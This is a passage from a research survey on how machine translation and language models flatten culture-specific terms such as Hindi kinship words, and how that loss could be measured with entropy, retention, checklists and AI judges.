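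Readers would then record what happened to each detail. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in hospital summaries, checks separately whether a detail belongs in a summary and whether the summary includes it. Its three labels for inclusion (absent, indirectly reflected and directly stated) would work well here. For example, the phrase "a traditional ceremony" would count as indirectly reflecting the original detail.

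An automatic similarity score would be a poor substitute for these readers. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a scoring model that gave a football summary 0.45 because it omitted some details, although experts considered it fully consistent with the article. The same model gave 0.89 to a summary that had the right names but made false claims about them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models directly state 60% of the ordinary details that three out of five people mentioned, but only 40% of the customs that as many people mentioned. That 20-point gap alone would not show that the models are at fault, because people also tend to change what they retell toward what they expect. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this effect in 1932, and *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) uses it to study speech. If a new group of people, working to the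 same word limit, stated 60% of the ordinary details and 50% of the customs, their gap would be 10 points, and the models' extra loss would be the remaining 10.

Repeating the test at 50, 100 and 200 words would help show where the loss occurs. If the customs are missing at 50 words but named at 200, the model can probably produce the terms but drops them before other details when space is short. If it still writes "a traditional ceremony" at 200 words, the problem is more likely its choice of words. Researchers could also ask for both Hindi and English summaries of a Hindi account. If a model names *joota chupai* in Hindi but writes "a wedding tradition" in English, it has selected the game for the summary but lost the specific reference when writing in English.

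## Why models lose these distinctions

When a model writes "a traditional ceremony" where it could have named the shoe-stealing game, the general wording has become more probable than the specific one. Researchers have proposed causes at every stage, from the training text to the rule that picks each word. But they have mostly tested these causes by counting distinct words or comparing sentence structures, and have seldom checked what happened to culture-specific items. The evidence therefore explains why output loses variety better than it explains why a particular custom is omitted.

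### Always taking the likeliest word

Suppose a Hindi story mentions a *diya*, and a translation system gives "lamp" a probability of 0.60, "oil lamp" 0.25 and "diya" 0.15. These invented probabilities might accurately reflect what human translators write. But a system that always takes the likeliest option will write "lamp" in every story, although two translators in five chose something more specific. Shannon entropy, the measure of variety that Suchdev and Lovato applied to names, gives the size of the loss:

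H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 0.44 + 0.50 + 0.41 = 1.35 bits

Always writing "lamp" reduces the 1.35 bits to zero. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities would keep all 1.35, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would keep 1.15.

*Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way, 2019) tested several translation systems trained on European Parliament debates. The systems translated the same sentences they had learned from, so unfamiliar material couldn't explain a loss. One system was a Transformer, the type of network that today's language models also use. The ratio of different words to total words was 63% lower in its French output than in the human French. The neural systems in this study could write only whole words. *Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) repeated the test with neural systems that could build words from parts, and the Transformer's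 loss shrank to 31%. All nine measures in the second study still showed less variety in the output than in the training text. That text already contained any standardizing by human translators, so the systems must have added this loss.

For example, the French word for "president" has a masculine and a feminine form. The masculine *président* appeared 93,774 times in the training text and 92,946 times in the Transformer's translation, while the feminine *présidente* fell from 1,490 to 617. The feminine plural appeared only eight times in the training text and not at all in the translation.

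Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, traced a similar loss to the decoding rule. They trained systems to translate English into French, German and Chinese, and classified the grammatical structures in a million sentence pairs per language. With beam search, which looks for the most probable translation, the output had 6% to 22% less structural variety than human translations. When they instead sampled words at random from the same systems' probabilities, the output had at least as much variety as the human translations. This shows that the systems had learned the variety but beam search reduced it. The bias toward structures close to the English was strongest where those structures already had a share of about 40% to 50%, as one would expect if beam search mainly affects choices between almost equally likely options. But beam search also favored source-like structures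 that human translators rarely used, which frequency alone doesn't explain.

Newer systems show a smaller version of this bias. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared eight systems with human translations from English into 54 languages. On its index of literalness, which runs from 0 to 1, human translations averaged 0.582. The larger of two NLLB-200 systems scored 0.615 with beam search and 0.583 with random sampling. But random sampling nearly doubled its error score, from 6.9 to 13.3 out of 25, so it is a poor way to restore variety. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from 2026, scored 0.594 while taking the most likely token at every step, so this rule evidently does less harm in a better model.

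A literal translation can sometimes do the opposite of flattening. Translating the saying about the lampstand that lights up other people literally keeps more of it than a free translation does. But a system that always picks the most common rendering can produce both stiff literal translations and flattened ones. It will sound stiff when that rendering copies the source, and it will flatten the concept when the rendering is a general word such as "lamp".

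### What the training text contains

Toury's law of growing standardization holds that translators tend to replace unusual features of a source text with options already common in the target language. A model trained on their translations may learn "lamp" as the normal translation of *diya* before any decoding rule affects its output.

Translated prose is distinctive. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) replaced every word in a large set of English paragraphs with its part of speech. They then trained a simple program to tell translations of 106 novels from novels originally written in English, and it was right 76% of the time. Only 28% of the human translations looked more like original English than like a translation, compared with 21% for Google Translate and 15% for TranslateGemma, a small Google model. The comparison novels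 date from 1800 to 1930, so the program may have classified some translations correctly only because they are modern.

In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this translationese in the examples that developers use to teach language models to translate. Three professional translators marked the unnatural passages in a sample of 500 examples. Such passages took up more than a fifth of the text in 40% of the English-Chinese examples and 34% of the German-English ones. The researchers then had a language model polish the examples, and two small models trained on the polished versions translated more naturally. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect. But it concerns stiff wording, and polishing awkward sentences could easily remove a culturally specific word such as *diya* as well.

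Missing examples are a problem, in addition to standardized ones. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label whether each of 5.6 million samples had cultural content, such as a festival, a food or a social norm. Most of the samples came from public datasets that developers use at different stages of training.

| Stage | Dataset | Cultural content, all samples | Cultural content, humanities and arts |
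|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | CulturaX | 65% | 88% |
| Learning to follow instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 49% |
| Learning preferences | UltraFeedback | 18% | 36% |
| Learning to reason | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26% |

Much of the drop comes from subject matter, since mathematics makes up about 40% of the Dolci samples and nearly 90% of the OpenThoughts samples. The share also falls within the humanities, although OpenThoughts had only 73 humanities samples.

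The contrast is probably exaggerated. The labeling model read whole web pages but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long page is more likely to mention something cultural, such as a festival. The researchers also took equal numbers of pages from most languages, which real training runs don't do. In some languages, the model's labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators, who often disagreed with each other too. The study also measured training data, not translations, so it shows where a model has few examples to learn from but not what it then gets wrong. The pattern isn't inevitable, however. In the Aya Dataset, whose instructions came from volunteers in many countries, 68% of the samples had cultural content.

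### English inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Normally, only the last list becomes a set of probabilities for the next token. A method called the *logit lens* applies that final conversion to an earlier layer:

pᵢ = softmax(W · norm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers from layer *i*, *norm* rescales it, W gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Wendler and colleagues (2024) and Schut and colleagues (2025) found with this method that the representations in the middle layers of multilingual models are close to English, even when the models write in other languages. A model translating the Hindi word *diya* into Tamil might therefore represent it as something like "lamp"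 in those layers.

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model first finds the right concept, largely regardless of the target language, then translates it internally, and that many failures happen in the second step. They had two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They counted a concept as found if any of the model's later layers, excluding the last, produced a correct word in any language other than the source. On average, Llama had found the concept in 59% of its failed translations and Aya in 50%. For Llama's failed translations from Spanish into Marathi, the figure was 91%.

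Only 49% of the correct intermediate words in Llama were in English, and only 31% in Aya. Most of the rest were in other languages with plenty of training text, so the popular claim that these models "think in English" is too simple.

This test can't show whether English removes a culturally specific meaning. The 400 concepts all started as English words, so the test included none that English lacks a word for, such as *sobremesa*. The logit lens also shows only the word that best fits a layer. A layer that reads as "lamp" might still encode the oil and the festival, and later layers might use that information. A better test would take two words that English merges, such as *mama* and *chacha*, and check whether the middle layers still distinguish them. If they do, researchers could alter the part of the layer that distinguishes them and see whether the translation changes.

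The effect of English is easier to study when a model visibly translates through it. *Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs* (Litvinova and Zavarzina, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model translated Russian and Lingala texts into English and back. The Russian texts kept most of their meaning, but the Lingala ones changed severely. Lingala, a major language of Central Africa, has far less training text than Russian. The measured changes could have come from English itself, from the model's weaker Lingala, or from weaker Lingala in the program that measured similarity. The experiment doesn't show what role English plays in a model's middle layers when it translates directly.

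Some researchers suspect that drawing languages closer together inside a model also erases local knowledge. Bafna and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on English tasks alone made a model represent matching sentences in different languages more similarly, which helps it apply what it learned in English to other languages. This is harmless for arithmetic, but if a model gives the same answer in Hindi and English about what guests eat at a wedding, at least one group of readers will probably get the wrong custom. Sahu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found no correlation between models' language skills and their cultural alignment. That suggests fluency doesn't bring local knowledge, but not that drawing languages closer together erased any. To show erasure, researchers would have to ask one model the same local questions before and after aligning its languages.

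### How a word splits into tokens

A tokenizer that lacks a token for a character splits the character into bytes, the units in which computers store text. The model must then predict several tokens correctly, and multiplying their probabilities can give an ordinary word a very low probability. The model could choose a general term over a specific one in a poorly covered script for this reason alone.

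Gambardella and colleagues offer some evidence from Japanese evidentials, the forms a speaker needs when describing other people's feelings. Llama 3's tokenizer broke certain adjectives ending in *-shii* into bytes when they were combined with an evidential, but it did not do this to adjectives such as *samui* ("cold"). The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for text to which a model assigns lower probability. Across all the adjectives, median perplexity was about 37,000 for the correct form and 6,900 for the incorrect form, so the model favored the incorrect one. When the researchers kept only the adjectives that split cleanly into tokens, the medians were 1,300 and 3,900, and the model favored the correct form.

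However, their translation test doesn't fit the tokenization explanation. Llama 3 used an evidential only for "embarrassed", whose Japanese adjective ends in *-shii*, and never for "cold" or "in pain", whose adjectives the tokenizer splits cleanly. The researchers note that the translation test used a differently trained version of the model and different prompts. Tokenization may still matter, but it can't be the main reason for those translation errors.

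*Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), a broader study of 15 models and 22 language pairs, measured how fully a model uses the tokens it has for a language. Lower use was associated with poorer translation, but a shortage of training text could cause both, so this doesn't show that better tokens would help. Lexical loss fell between 2019 and 2021, after systems began to build words from parts, which is clearer evidence that the choice of units matters.

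### Rewarding familiar prose

After pretraining, developers often ask people, or another model, which of two answers is better, and train the model to produce more answers like the winners. A standard form of this training aims for

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where *r* is the reward and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a sentence with "lamp" to the same sentence with "diya", and the model begins by writing each half the time. In the usual model of preferences, odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a reward difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the odds of "lamp" over "diya" become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model would then write "lamp" 98% of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the other word.

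Real training only approximates this formula, and raters judge whole answers, so a single word seldom has such a clear effect. The result also depends on who rates the answers. The Japanese readers who judged *Dream of the Red Chamber* included professors and students, and the professors' ratings might train a model to keep more details like the lampstand than the students' ratings would.

*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025), a position paper, cites studies suggesting that preference training and other fine-tuning can reduce variety. It also cites a 2025 study in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, though that study concerned free generation rather than translation. Nobody seems to have compared how the same model translates culture-specific items before and after preference training, so it remains a reasonable conjecture that this training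 contributes to flattening.

Developers also use automatic quality scores to compare systems and filter training examples. If these scores rewarded smooth English, they would push systems toward it. Griebel and Underwood found no such tendency in COMET-KIWI, a program that scores a translation against its source. Paragraphs with more English-like grammar scored very slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words and −0.02 for longer ones. But the measure of grammar ignored word choice, so "They lit the diya" and "they lit the lamp" would get the same result. COMET-KIWI could still favor familiar vocabulary.

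### Knowledge that goes unused

Sometimes a model has the knowledge for a better translation but doesn't use it, as with the CanMT model that chose "stubbornness" in a quiz but wrote "heart-eyed" in its translation. Models in the kinship benchmark also recognized many terms that they failed to produce, though easy questions inflated the gap between recognition and production.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in style. In one example, a language model translated "cats suffer night blindness" into Chinese with a word for "suffer" that Chinese speakers don't normally use for illnesses. Asking GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, to translate into natural prose didn't reliably prevent this kind of unnatural wording, known as translationese. But when the researchers asked it to polish its own translations, the share of documents with substantial translationese fell from 43% to 25%. They suggest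 that fine-tuning examples had trained the model to treat "translate" as a request to follow the source text closely, while "polish" drew on its broader training in the target language.

GPT-4 Turbo could already write more natural sentences, whereas Bafna and colleagues describe models that find the concept but can't produce the Marathi word. Such a model may never have learned the word, in which case asking again won't supply it. The distinction also matters for flattened terms. If a model can produce *diya* but writes "lamp", a second request might recover the word, provided the model works from the Hindi again. Revising only the English won't recover it, because the English doesn't show that the lamp was a diya.

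### How losses could feed back

A single job can pass text through several models in turn. A publisher might translate a book with one, polish the translation with a second and summarize the result with a third. If the first model turns *diya* into "lamp", the later ones can't restore *diya* without the original text.

Models' translations generally became less literal when Marmonier and colleagues asked the models to improve their own work up to four times. The smaller Gemma 4 model fell from 0.609 to 0.535 on their index, well below the human average. But the models decided how many versions to write and produced a fifth version in less than a quarter of cases, so the last versions may come from a different mix of texts than the first. The researchers didn't check whether specific terms survived.

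Models also revised human translations. They changed between 87% and 99% of the drafts, while human editors changed 52%. The human editors were slightly more likely to revise literal drafts, and the models were slightly more likely to revise free ones. A publisher who has a model check a human translation could therefore lose some of the translator's more inventive solutions, although the correlations were about 0.1 or less and the models changed most drafts anyway.

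Machine translations that lose these distinctions can also become training data for later models. Vanmassenhove cites a 2024 study that found that machine translations make up a substantial part of the multilingual web, so developers who train on web pages will take in some of this text. A Wikipedia in a small language could be especially vulnerable, because a few people with a translation tool can add articles faster than the other editors can correct them. That Wikipedia may also be one of the largest collections of text in the language. It is unknown how much culturally specific vocabulary has already disappeared this way.

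Experiments have shown that when models train repeatedly on model output, rare events disappear first. This happens because a training set can leave them out by chance. If a system writes "diya" 15% of the time and the next training set includes ten mentions of the lamp, the chance that none of them says "diya" is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. A model trained only on that set could never learn the word. With a hundred mentions, the chance is less than one in ten million. Small collections of text are at risk even if the system picks each word in proportion to its probability. A system that always picks the most likely word would remove "diya" in a single round.

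These experiments differ from ordinary practice, in which developers mix old and new text from many sources. Human writing in that mix can bring rare words back. In an older experiment, Vanmassenhove and colleagues also trained systems to translate machine-made English into human French and Spanish. The English made by neural systems had lost most of its vocabulary, but neural systems trained on it produced slightly more varied output on new sentences than those trained on human English. This seems to be because the systems still learned to write from human text.

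People could also become part of the feedback loop by adopting models' vocabulary in their own writing. Vanmassenhove cites a study that found the use of words such as "delve" rose sharply in medical abstracts after public language models were released. This shows that model vocabulary reaches published writing, but not that writers have stopped using other words. Vanmassenhove expects rare and culturally significant forms to decline, but acknowledges that future models may avoid the problem and that some researchers would see the change as useful standardization. The prediction is plausible, but so far it extrapolates from laboratory experiments and older translation systems.

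### Which causes better models would remove

More capable models should avoid many of the failures that occur when a model produces the final word. Bafna and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a 70-billion-parameter version on four language pairs. The two found the right concept about equally often, but the larger model more often went on to write the correct word, though failures at this stage were still common. Better tokenizers should help with poorly covered scripts. Stronger models may also need less prompting to use what they have learned, though Claude Opus 5.5 still needed an explanation before it rhymed the wolf's couplet.

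A more capable model helps less when the information is missing. If nobody has written down what a village calls a particular lamp, a larger model can't learn the name from the web. And if preference training rewards familiar words, a stronger model might use them more reliably, unless developers changed what the raters wanted.

Homogenization could persist even if every translation were excellent. A model that always wrote "diya, a small oil lamp" would not flatten the concept, but Hindi stories translated that way would sound more alike than the same stories translated by a dozen people.

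## How flattening can be measured

Suppose a model translates a thousand Hindi sentences, each mentioning one of five kinds of uncle. A fluency score won't show whether readers can still tell the uncles apart, because the English may be fluent either way. A direct measure of flattening is how much one can tell from the English about which kind of uncle was in the Hindi. Most published measures instead track properties such as word variety or how close two texts are in overall meaning, and some score a flattened translation higher than one that keeps the distinction.

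### Retention in bits

Information theory gives retention an exact form. If S is the term in the source and O is what the translation puts in its place, then

Retention = [H(S) − H(S | O)] / H(S)

H(S) is the Shannon entropy of the source terms, which measures how uncertain a reader is about the term before seeing the translation. H(S | O) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

If the five Hindi terms are equally common, H(S) is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If every term becomes "uncle", the reader is as uncertain as before and no information survives. Suppose instead that the translation keeps only the side of the family. Three of the terms are paternal (*tau*, *chacha* and *phupha*) and two are maternal (*mama* and *mausa*), so the remaining uncertainty is

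H(S | O) = 3/5 × log₂ 3 + 2/5 × log₂ 2 = 1.35 bits

That leaves 0.97 bits, which is 42% of the original information.

| What the translation does | Variety in the output | Retention | Uncles a trusting reader gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes each uncle exactly | 2.32 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps only the side of the family | 0.97 bits | 42% | 40% |
| Always writes "uncle" | 0 bits | 0% | 20% |
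| Names one of the five at random | 2.32 bits | 0% | 20% |
| Always swaps *mama* and *chacha* | 2.32 bits | 100% | 60% |

The trusting reader believes whatever the English states and guesses when it leaves several uncles possible. The last row shows why measuring retention isn't enough. Anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it, so in Chen and Chen's terms it is a shift rather than a collapse. But a trusting reader would be wrong about two uncles in five. A test should therefore report how often readers are right as well as how much they could recover.

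Retention can also hide the loss of rare terms. If 80% of the uncles are *chachas* and each of the other four kinds makes up 5%, a model that translates *chacha* exactly and calls everyone else "uncle" scores 64%, although it has merged four of the five terms.

Low retention does not prove flattening, because the reader may already know the missing detail. For example, translating a birthday card's greeting as "Dear Uncle" can drop whether he is a maternal or paternal uncle, but the uncle already knows this.

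### Counting what happened to each item

A simpler method is to list the culture-specific items in the source and count how many the translator kept, generalized, replaced or dropped. Some items fit more than one label, so the method needs rules for choosing between them. In the mathematics problems, for example, "generalized" took precedence over "localized". Agreement between coders also doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. Suchdev and Lovato report their highest agreement for Bengali, which neither coder knew.

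Han and colleagues built a test of 7,959 Chinese expressions with English translations and gave each faulty translation one main label out of seven, chosen by a fixed order that starts with omission. A translation that makes a term generic and also changes the level of politeness therefore counts as one error. Any such count also gives all losses equal weight, so losing the name of a bun counts as much as losing which side of the family has hemophilia.

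People have to do much of this labeling because the usual automatic scores barely detect flattening. Han and colleagues compared five scores with human judgments of whether a translation conveyed the cultural expression correctly. COMET, a neural score, had the highest correlation with those judgments, at 0.45, while BLEU, a word-matching score, had 0.30. Among the scores they tested on particular errors, all fell when a translation omitted the expression, but word-matching scores did not detect generic replacements and neural scores detected them only partly. This is a serious weakness for measuring flattening, since a generic word usually leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

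Their own scorer, ACRE, first asks a language model whether the translation conveys the right concept. If it doesn't, the score is zero. If it does, the score is a weighted sum:

ACRE = valid × (α × fidelity + β × clarity)

The judge model receives a one-sentence explanation of each expression, written by human annotators. ACRE's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments. In a separate check on one system's translations, the correlation was 0.88. It fell to 0.62 without the explanations but only to 0.85 without the reference translations, so the explanations evidently helped the judge model more.

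ACRE can also miss flattening, because it accepts paraphrases of idioms and slang that keep the force and register. A translation could drop the lampstand from the complaint about Baoyu and still score well.

### How varied the words are

Lexical diversity is even easier to calculate. The simplest measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. It falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so comparisons need samples of equal length. It can also rise while culture-specific words disappear, for example when an editor changes every *diya* to "lamp" and adds a dozen new adjectives.

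Entropy avoids some of this by measuring one kind of item at a time, such as the names in a set of stories before and after translation. Small samples make entropy look too low, because rare values may not turn up. A standard correction adds

(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where K is the number of different values and N is the number of observations. For ten different names in 20 stories, it adds 0.32 bits. That is more than the average loss in the mathematics problems, so a study that skipped the correction could easily mistake a difference in sample size for a loss of variety.

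No correction fixes the problem in the fourth row of the table. A system that picks a type of uncle at random can produce output as varied as the Hindi, but it loses the information about which uncle was meant. Entropy is a good measure of homogenization, but it can't show whether each output matches its source.

The variety a program measures may also differ from the variety people notice. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), 11 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o responses were meaningfully different. Their judgments correlated at 0.78 with a measure based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), 0.63 with one based on vocabulary, and only 0.28 with one based on how much a program could compress the text. The prompts asked for things like riddles and facts, so the exact figures may not hold for translations.

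### Similarity of meaning, and a study of Indian storytelling

Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The similarity score for a whole story will hardly change when "my mother's brother" becomes "my uncle", so a high score is poor evidence that small distinctions survived. A small study from August 2026 shows that a low score can also mislead.

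Rathore tested free generation with 54 short stories that Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote in the styles of Rajasthan's Pabuji epic, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. For each tradition, Rathore averaged the embeddings of 10 to 21 authentic passages in English translation and measured how close the models' stories came to that average.

| Tradition | English prompts | Regional-language prompts | Drop |
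|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthani | 0.73 | 0.47 (Hindi) | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 0.62 | 0.50 (Tamil) | 0.11 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.39 (Bengali) | 0.27 |

Rathore mainly interprets the results as showing that prompts in the regional language made the stories less faithful to the tradition. But Rathore compared stories in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali with English passages, using an encoder trained mainly on English. Such an encoder might give a low score even to a perfect Hindi retelling of the epic. Rathore acknowledges that this "plausibly inflates" the drop in scores, and the results don't rule out that it explains the entire drop.

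A simple check would be to translate the stories from the English prompts into Hindi and score them again. If their scores also fell by about 0.26, the drop would reflect the encoder and the change of language rather than worse storytelling.

The study's evidence of homogenization has a similar weakness. The similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 between traditions compare averages of nine stories each, and averaging cancels out what is peculiar to individual stories. Suppose two stories from the same tradition had a similarity of 0.6 and two from different traditions had 0.4. The averages of nine stories would then have a similarity of

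0.4 / (1/9 + 8/9 × 0.6) = 0.62

A third of the stories were also in languages the encoder may represent poorly, which could make those stories look alike. Most importantly, Rathore gives no corresponding figure for the authentic passages, so readers can't tell whether 0.62 is high.

For both models, the stories were closer to their own tradition than to the other two, by about 0.1 to 0.2, which counts against complete sameness. Part of this difference may come from names such as Pabuji, which appeared in both the prompts and the authentic passages.

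### Translating there and back

Back-translation lets researchers compare two texts in the same language, so the result doesn't depend on an encoder that represents one language better than another. The test has to start from the language that makes the distinction. If it starts with the English sentence "I hired a worker", a translation into a language that marks gender can add a guess about the worker's gender, but the guess disappears when the sentence is translated back into English.

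For the five Hindi terms for "uncle", the round trip starts from Hindi, but the score can still be too high or too low. If all five terms become "uncle" in English and then *chacha* in Hindi, one in five comes back intact even though the English lost the distinctions between them. If a term is correctly translated as "my mother's brother" but wrongly translated back as *chacha*, the score records a loss even though the English kept the meaning.

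Repeating a round-trip translation doesn't help much in measuring flattening. *Downstream Effects of Translation Scale with Language Difficulty* describes a test that repeatedly translated English texts into eight languages and back, then used the results for searching and for extracting findings from radiology reports. Performance dropped in the early rounds and then leveled off. Flattened terms might follow the same pattern. Once *sobremesa* has become "after-dinner conversation", further rounds can remove little more, so the text may stop changing even though it has lost some of the original meaning.

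Besides comparing each text with its back-translation, Litvinova and Zavarzina checked whether it kept the same neighbors (the texts closest to it in meaning). Even the Russian texts, which had changed little in meaning, kept their neighbors only moderately well. This suggests that a text can look almost unchanged by itself while its relations to other texts shift, which matters for homogenization. Checking neighbors still doesn't identify which word caused the shift.

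### Labels that change in translation

Another approach is to translate texts that people have already labeled, label the translations again, and count how many labels changed. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues did this in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), using English tweets labeled for severity of depression or type of irony. Six systems, including Google Translate, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, translated the tweets into Bengali and Greek. Three language models then labeled the translations by majority vote, and native speakers reviewed unclear cases.

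With a plain request to translate, 78% to 89% of the "severe depression" labels stayed the same, but only 47% to 59% of the "mild" ones did. In a leftover category called "other irony", 4% or less of the labels stayed the same.

These numbers don't show how much translation changed the tweets, because the study reports no new labels for the original English versions. New annotators may disagree with the old ones even when nothing has been translated. The result for "other irony" seems more likely to come from annotators rarely using that category than from all six systems destroying it. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, does include new labels for the original text. Four bilingual annotators relabeled untranslated English examples and matched the original labels only 71% of the time on average. If the same people matched 65% of the labels on translations,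 translation would explain about 6 points of the 35-point disagreement.

Kabir and colleagues argue that labels drift mostly in culturally sensitive subjects. They compared the tweets with product reviews, where positive and negative reviews kept their label about 90% of the time or more. But only 40% to 48% of neutral reviews kept theirs, no better than tweets labeled as mild depression, so middle categories may be hard to label in any subject.

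They also used a measure called KL divergence, which compares the overall mix of labels before (P) and after (Q):

D = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

This measure is zero if a hundred tweets change from mild to severe and a hundred others change from severe to mild. For the depression tweets, it stayed below 0.08 even though about half of the mild labels had changed.

Labels can detect some flattening. Native speakers noticed that when the prompt gave the model a local persona, the model sometimes replaced "suicide" with "dark thoughts", which could easily make a tweet seem less serious. But labels are too coarse to detect the loss of most culture-specific items. One tweet says "I'm not a Lohan anymore", referring to the actress Lindsay Lohan's public troubles. The translations lost the reference, but such a tweet could keep its irony label.

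### When the flattened version scores higher

Quality ratings depend on what the raters count as good. Yuan and colleagues illustrate each rating scale for CanMT, the test built from six novels, with a better and a worse translation. Their example for cultural adaptation is a Chinese saying that Cao Cao, a warlord of the second and third centuries, arrives as soon as people mention him. They rate "Well, speak of the devil" as a better translation than "It is truly speaking Cao Cao, Cao Cao arrives."

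The second version is in broken English, so it would lose the comparison no matter what it said about Cao Cao. A fairer comparison would use "Speak of Cao Cao, and here he comes", perhaps with a few words about who he was. The scoring guide would put that version at a disadvantage too. Raters are supposed to value core cultural elements, but any widely recognized translation can earn full marks for adaptation. For contextual accuracy, a thorough and accurate translation gets 6 out of 7 if it isn't the most accepted one.

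The overall score is the plain average of five scales, so it can favor a familiar idiom over a more faithful translation. For example, "speak of the devil" might get 3 for fidelity and 7 on the other four scales, for an average of 6.2. A fluent version that keeps Cao Cao might get 7 for fidelity, 6 for contextual accuracy and for function, and 5 for adaptation and for naturalness, for an average of 5.8. That ranking suits sitcom banter, but not a novel whose characters keep alluding to Chinese history.

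In CanMT's examples, the preferred translation sometimes uses the less familiar term, such as "pipa", the name of a Chinese lute, instead of "banjo". But in an example for the fidelity scale, which is meant to protect literal meaning, the preferred translation changes ten *li* to "about five kilometers", which keeps the distance but drops the Chinese unit.

*Beyond Words Alone* (2026) scores translations from 0 to 3, and a 3 requires the translation to suit the English cultural context and the reading habits of English social-media users. A translation that kept an unfamiliar term and explained it might get a 2 for slightly unidiomatic English. This standard is reasonable for social media, but a developer who trained a general translation system on such scores would be teaching it to adapt culturally specific concepts to English-speaking culture.

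### Checklists and AI judges

A checklist makes explicit what a translation is judged on. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write roughly 16 yes-or-no questions for each of 5,624 scenes from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. The questions cover meaning, intent and social fit, such as whether a Korean translation uses the polite speech level. All ten systems did best on meaning and worst on social fit.

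Four ordinary quality scores missed many of these failures. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that each score ranked in its top quarter, 10% to 12% passed no more than 60% of their checklist questions. Of those in the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% passed at least 90%. This disagreement doesn't prove that the checklist is right. One accurate but formal Korean translation passed only 2 of its 23 questions because it sounded too cold, which suggests that several questions penalized the same fault.

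Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers, including those about its own translations, so Haznitrama and Oh tested its judging in several ways. When they reversed the questions so that the correct answer changed from yes to no, accuracy fell by 6 points for Gemini, 24 for GPT-5.4 and 58 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means that DeepSeek often answered yes because of the wording instead of checking the translation. They also planted faults in translations, and the three judges detected 81% to 90% of them. A test of flattening could similarly change "my mother's brother" to "my uncle" and check whether the judge detects the loss.

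### When sameness is good

A hospital that translates *mama* as "mother's brother" should do so every time, but a novel's translator shouldn't make every character speak the same way. Dhingra (2026) argues more generally in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that variation in a model's output is good or bad only in relation to an aim. An answer to a question about chronic pain needs consistent facts about doses and also a range of possible treatments. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators should first decide what kind of difference matters for the task.

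Using the same wording in translations of different texts is appropriate if the sources used the same term in the same sense, but it loses meaning if they differed in a way that mattered. The translation's purpose matters too. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) quotes the sentence "I saw Merkel eating a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE." A reader who doesn't know that these are a politician, a doughnut, a bakery and a train won't understand the sentence, and a client may want them replaced with American counterparts. A score for retaining cultural references would then penalize the translator for following instructions.

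Some scholars object to scoring culture at all. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025) argues that culture changes and depends on relationships, so fixing it in a dataset risks stereotyping the people it describes. The paper says evaluators should begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?"

This is a good argument against calling any single number a measure of culture, but a weaker one against measuring a single distinction. Researchers don't need a definition of Indian culture to check whether a model can translate five kinship terms for uncles and keep them distinct. Mwesigwa's question can even improve the test by directing researchers to situations where a distinction matters, such as the consultation about hemophilia. The objection still applies to the choice of test items. A test made up of festivals and foods would present a community as little more than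 those things, however carefully researchers scored it.

### Who should judge

People from the source culture are best placed to say which distinctions matter, but they can't easily judge what a foreign reader will understand. A bilingual rater who has just read *mama* may take "uncle" to mean the mother's brother without noticing that the English word doesn't specify which uncle. Readers who know only the target language won't fill in that detail from the source, but they can't see what is missing. In Haznitrama and Oh's study, 18% to 43% of the question types required knowledge of the source that such readers lacked.

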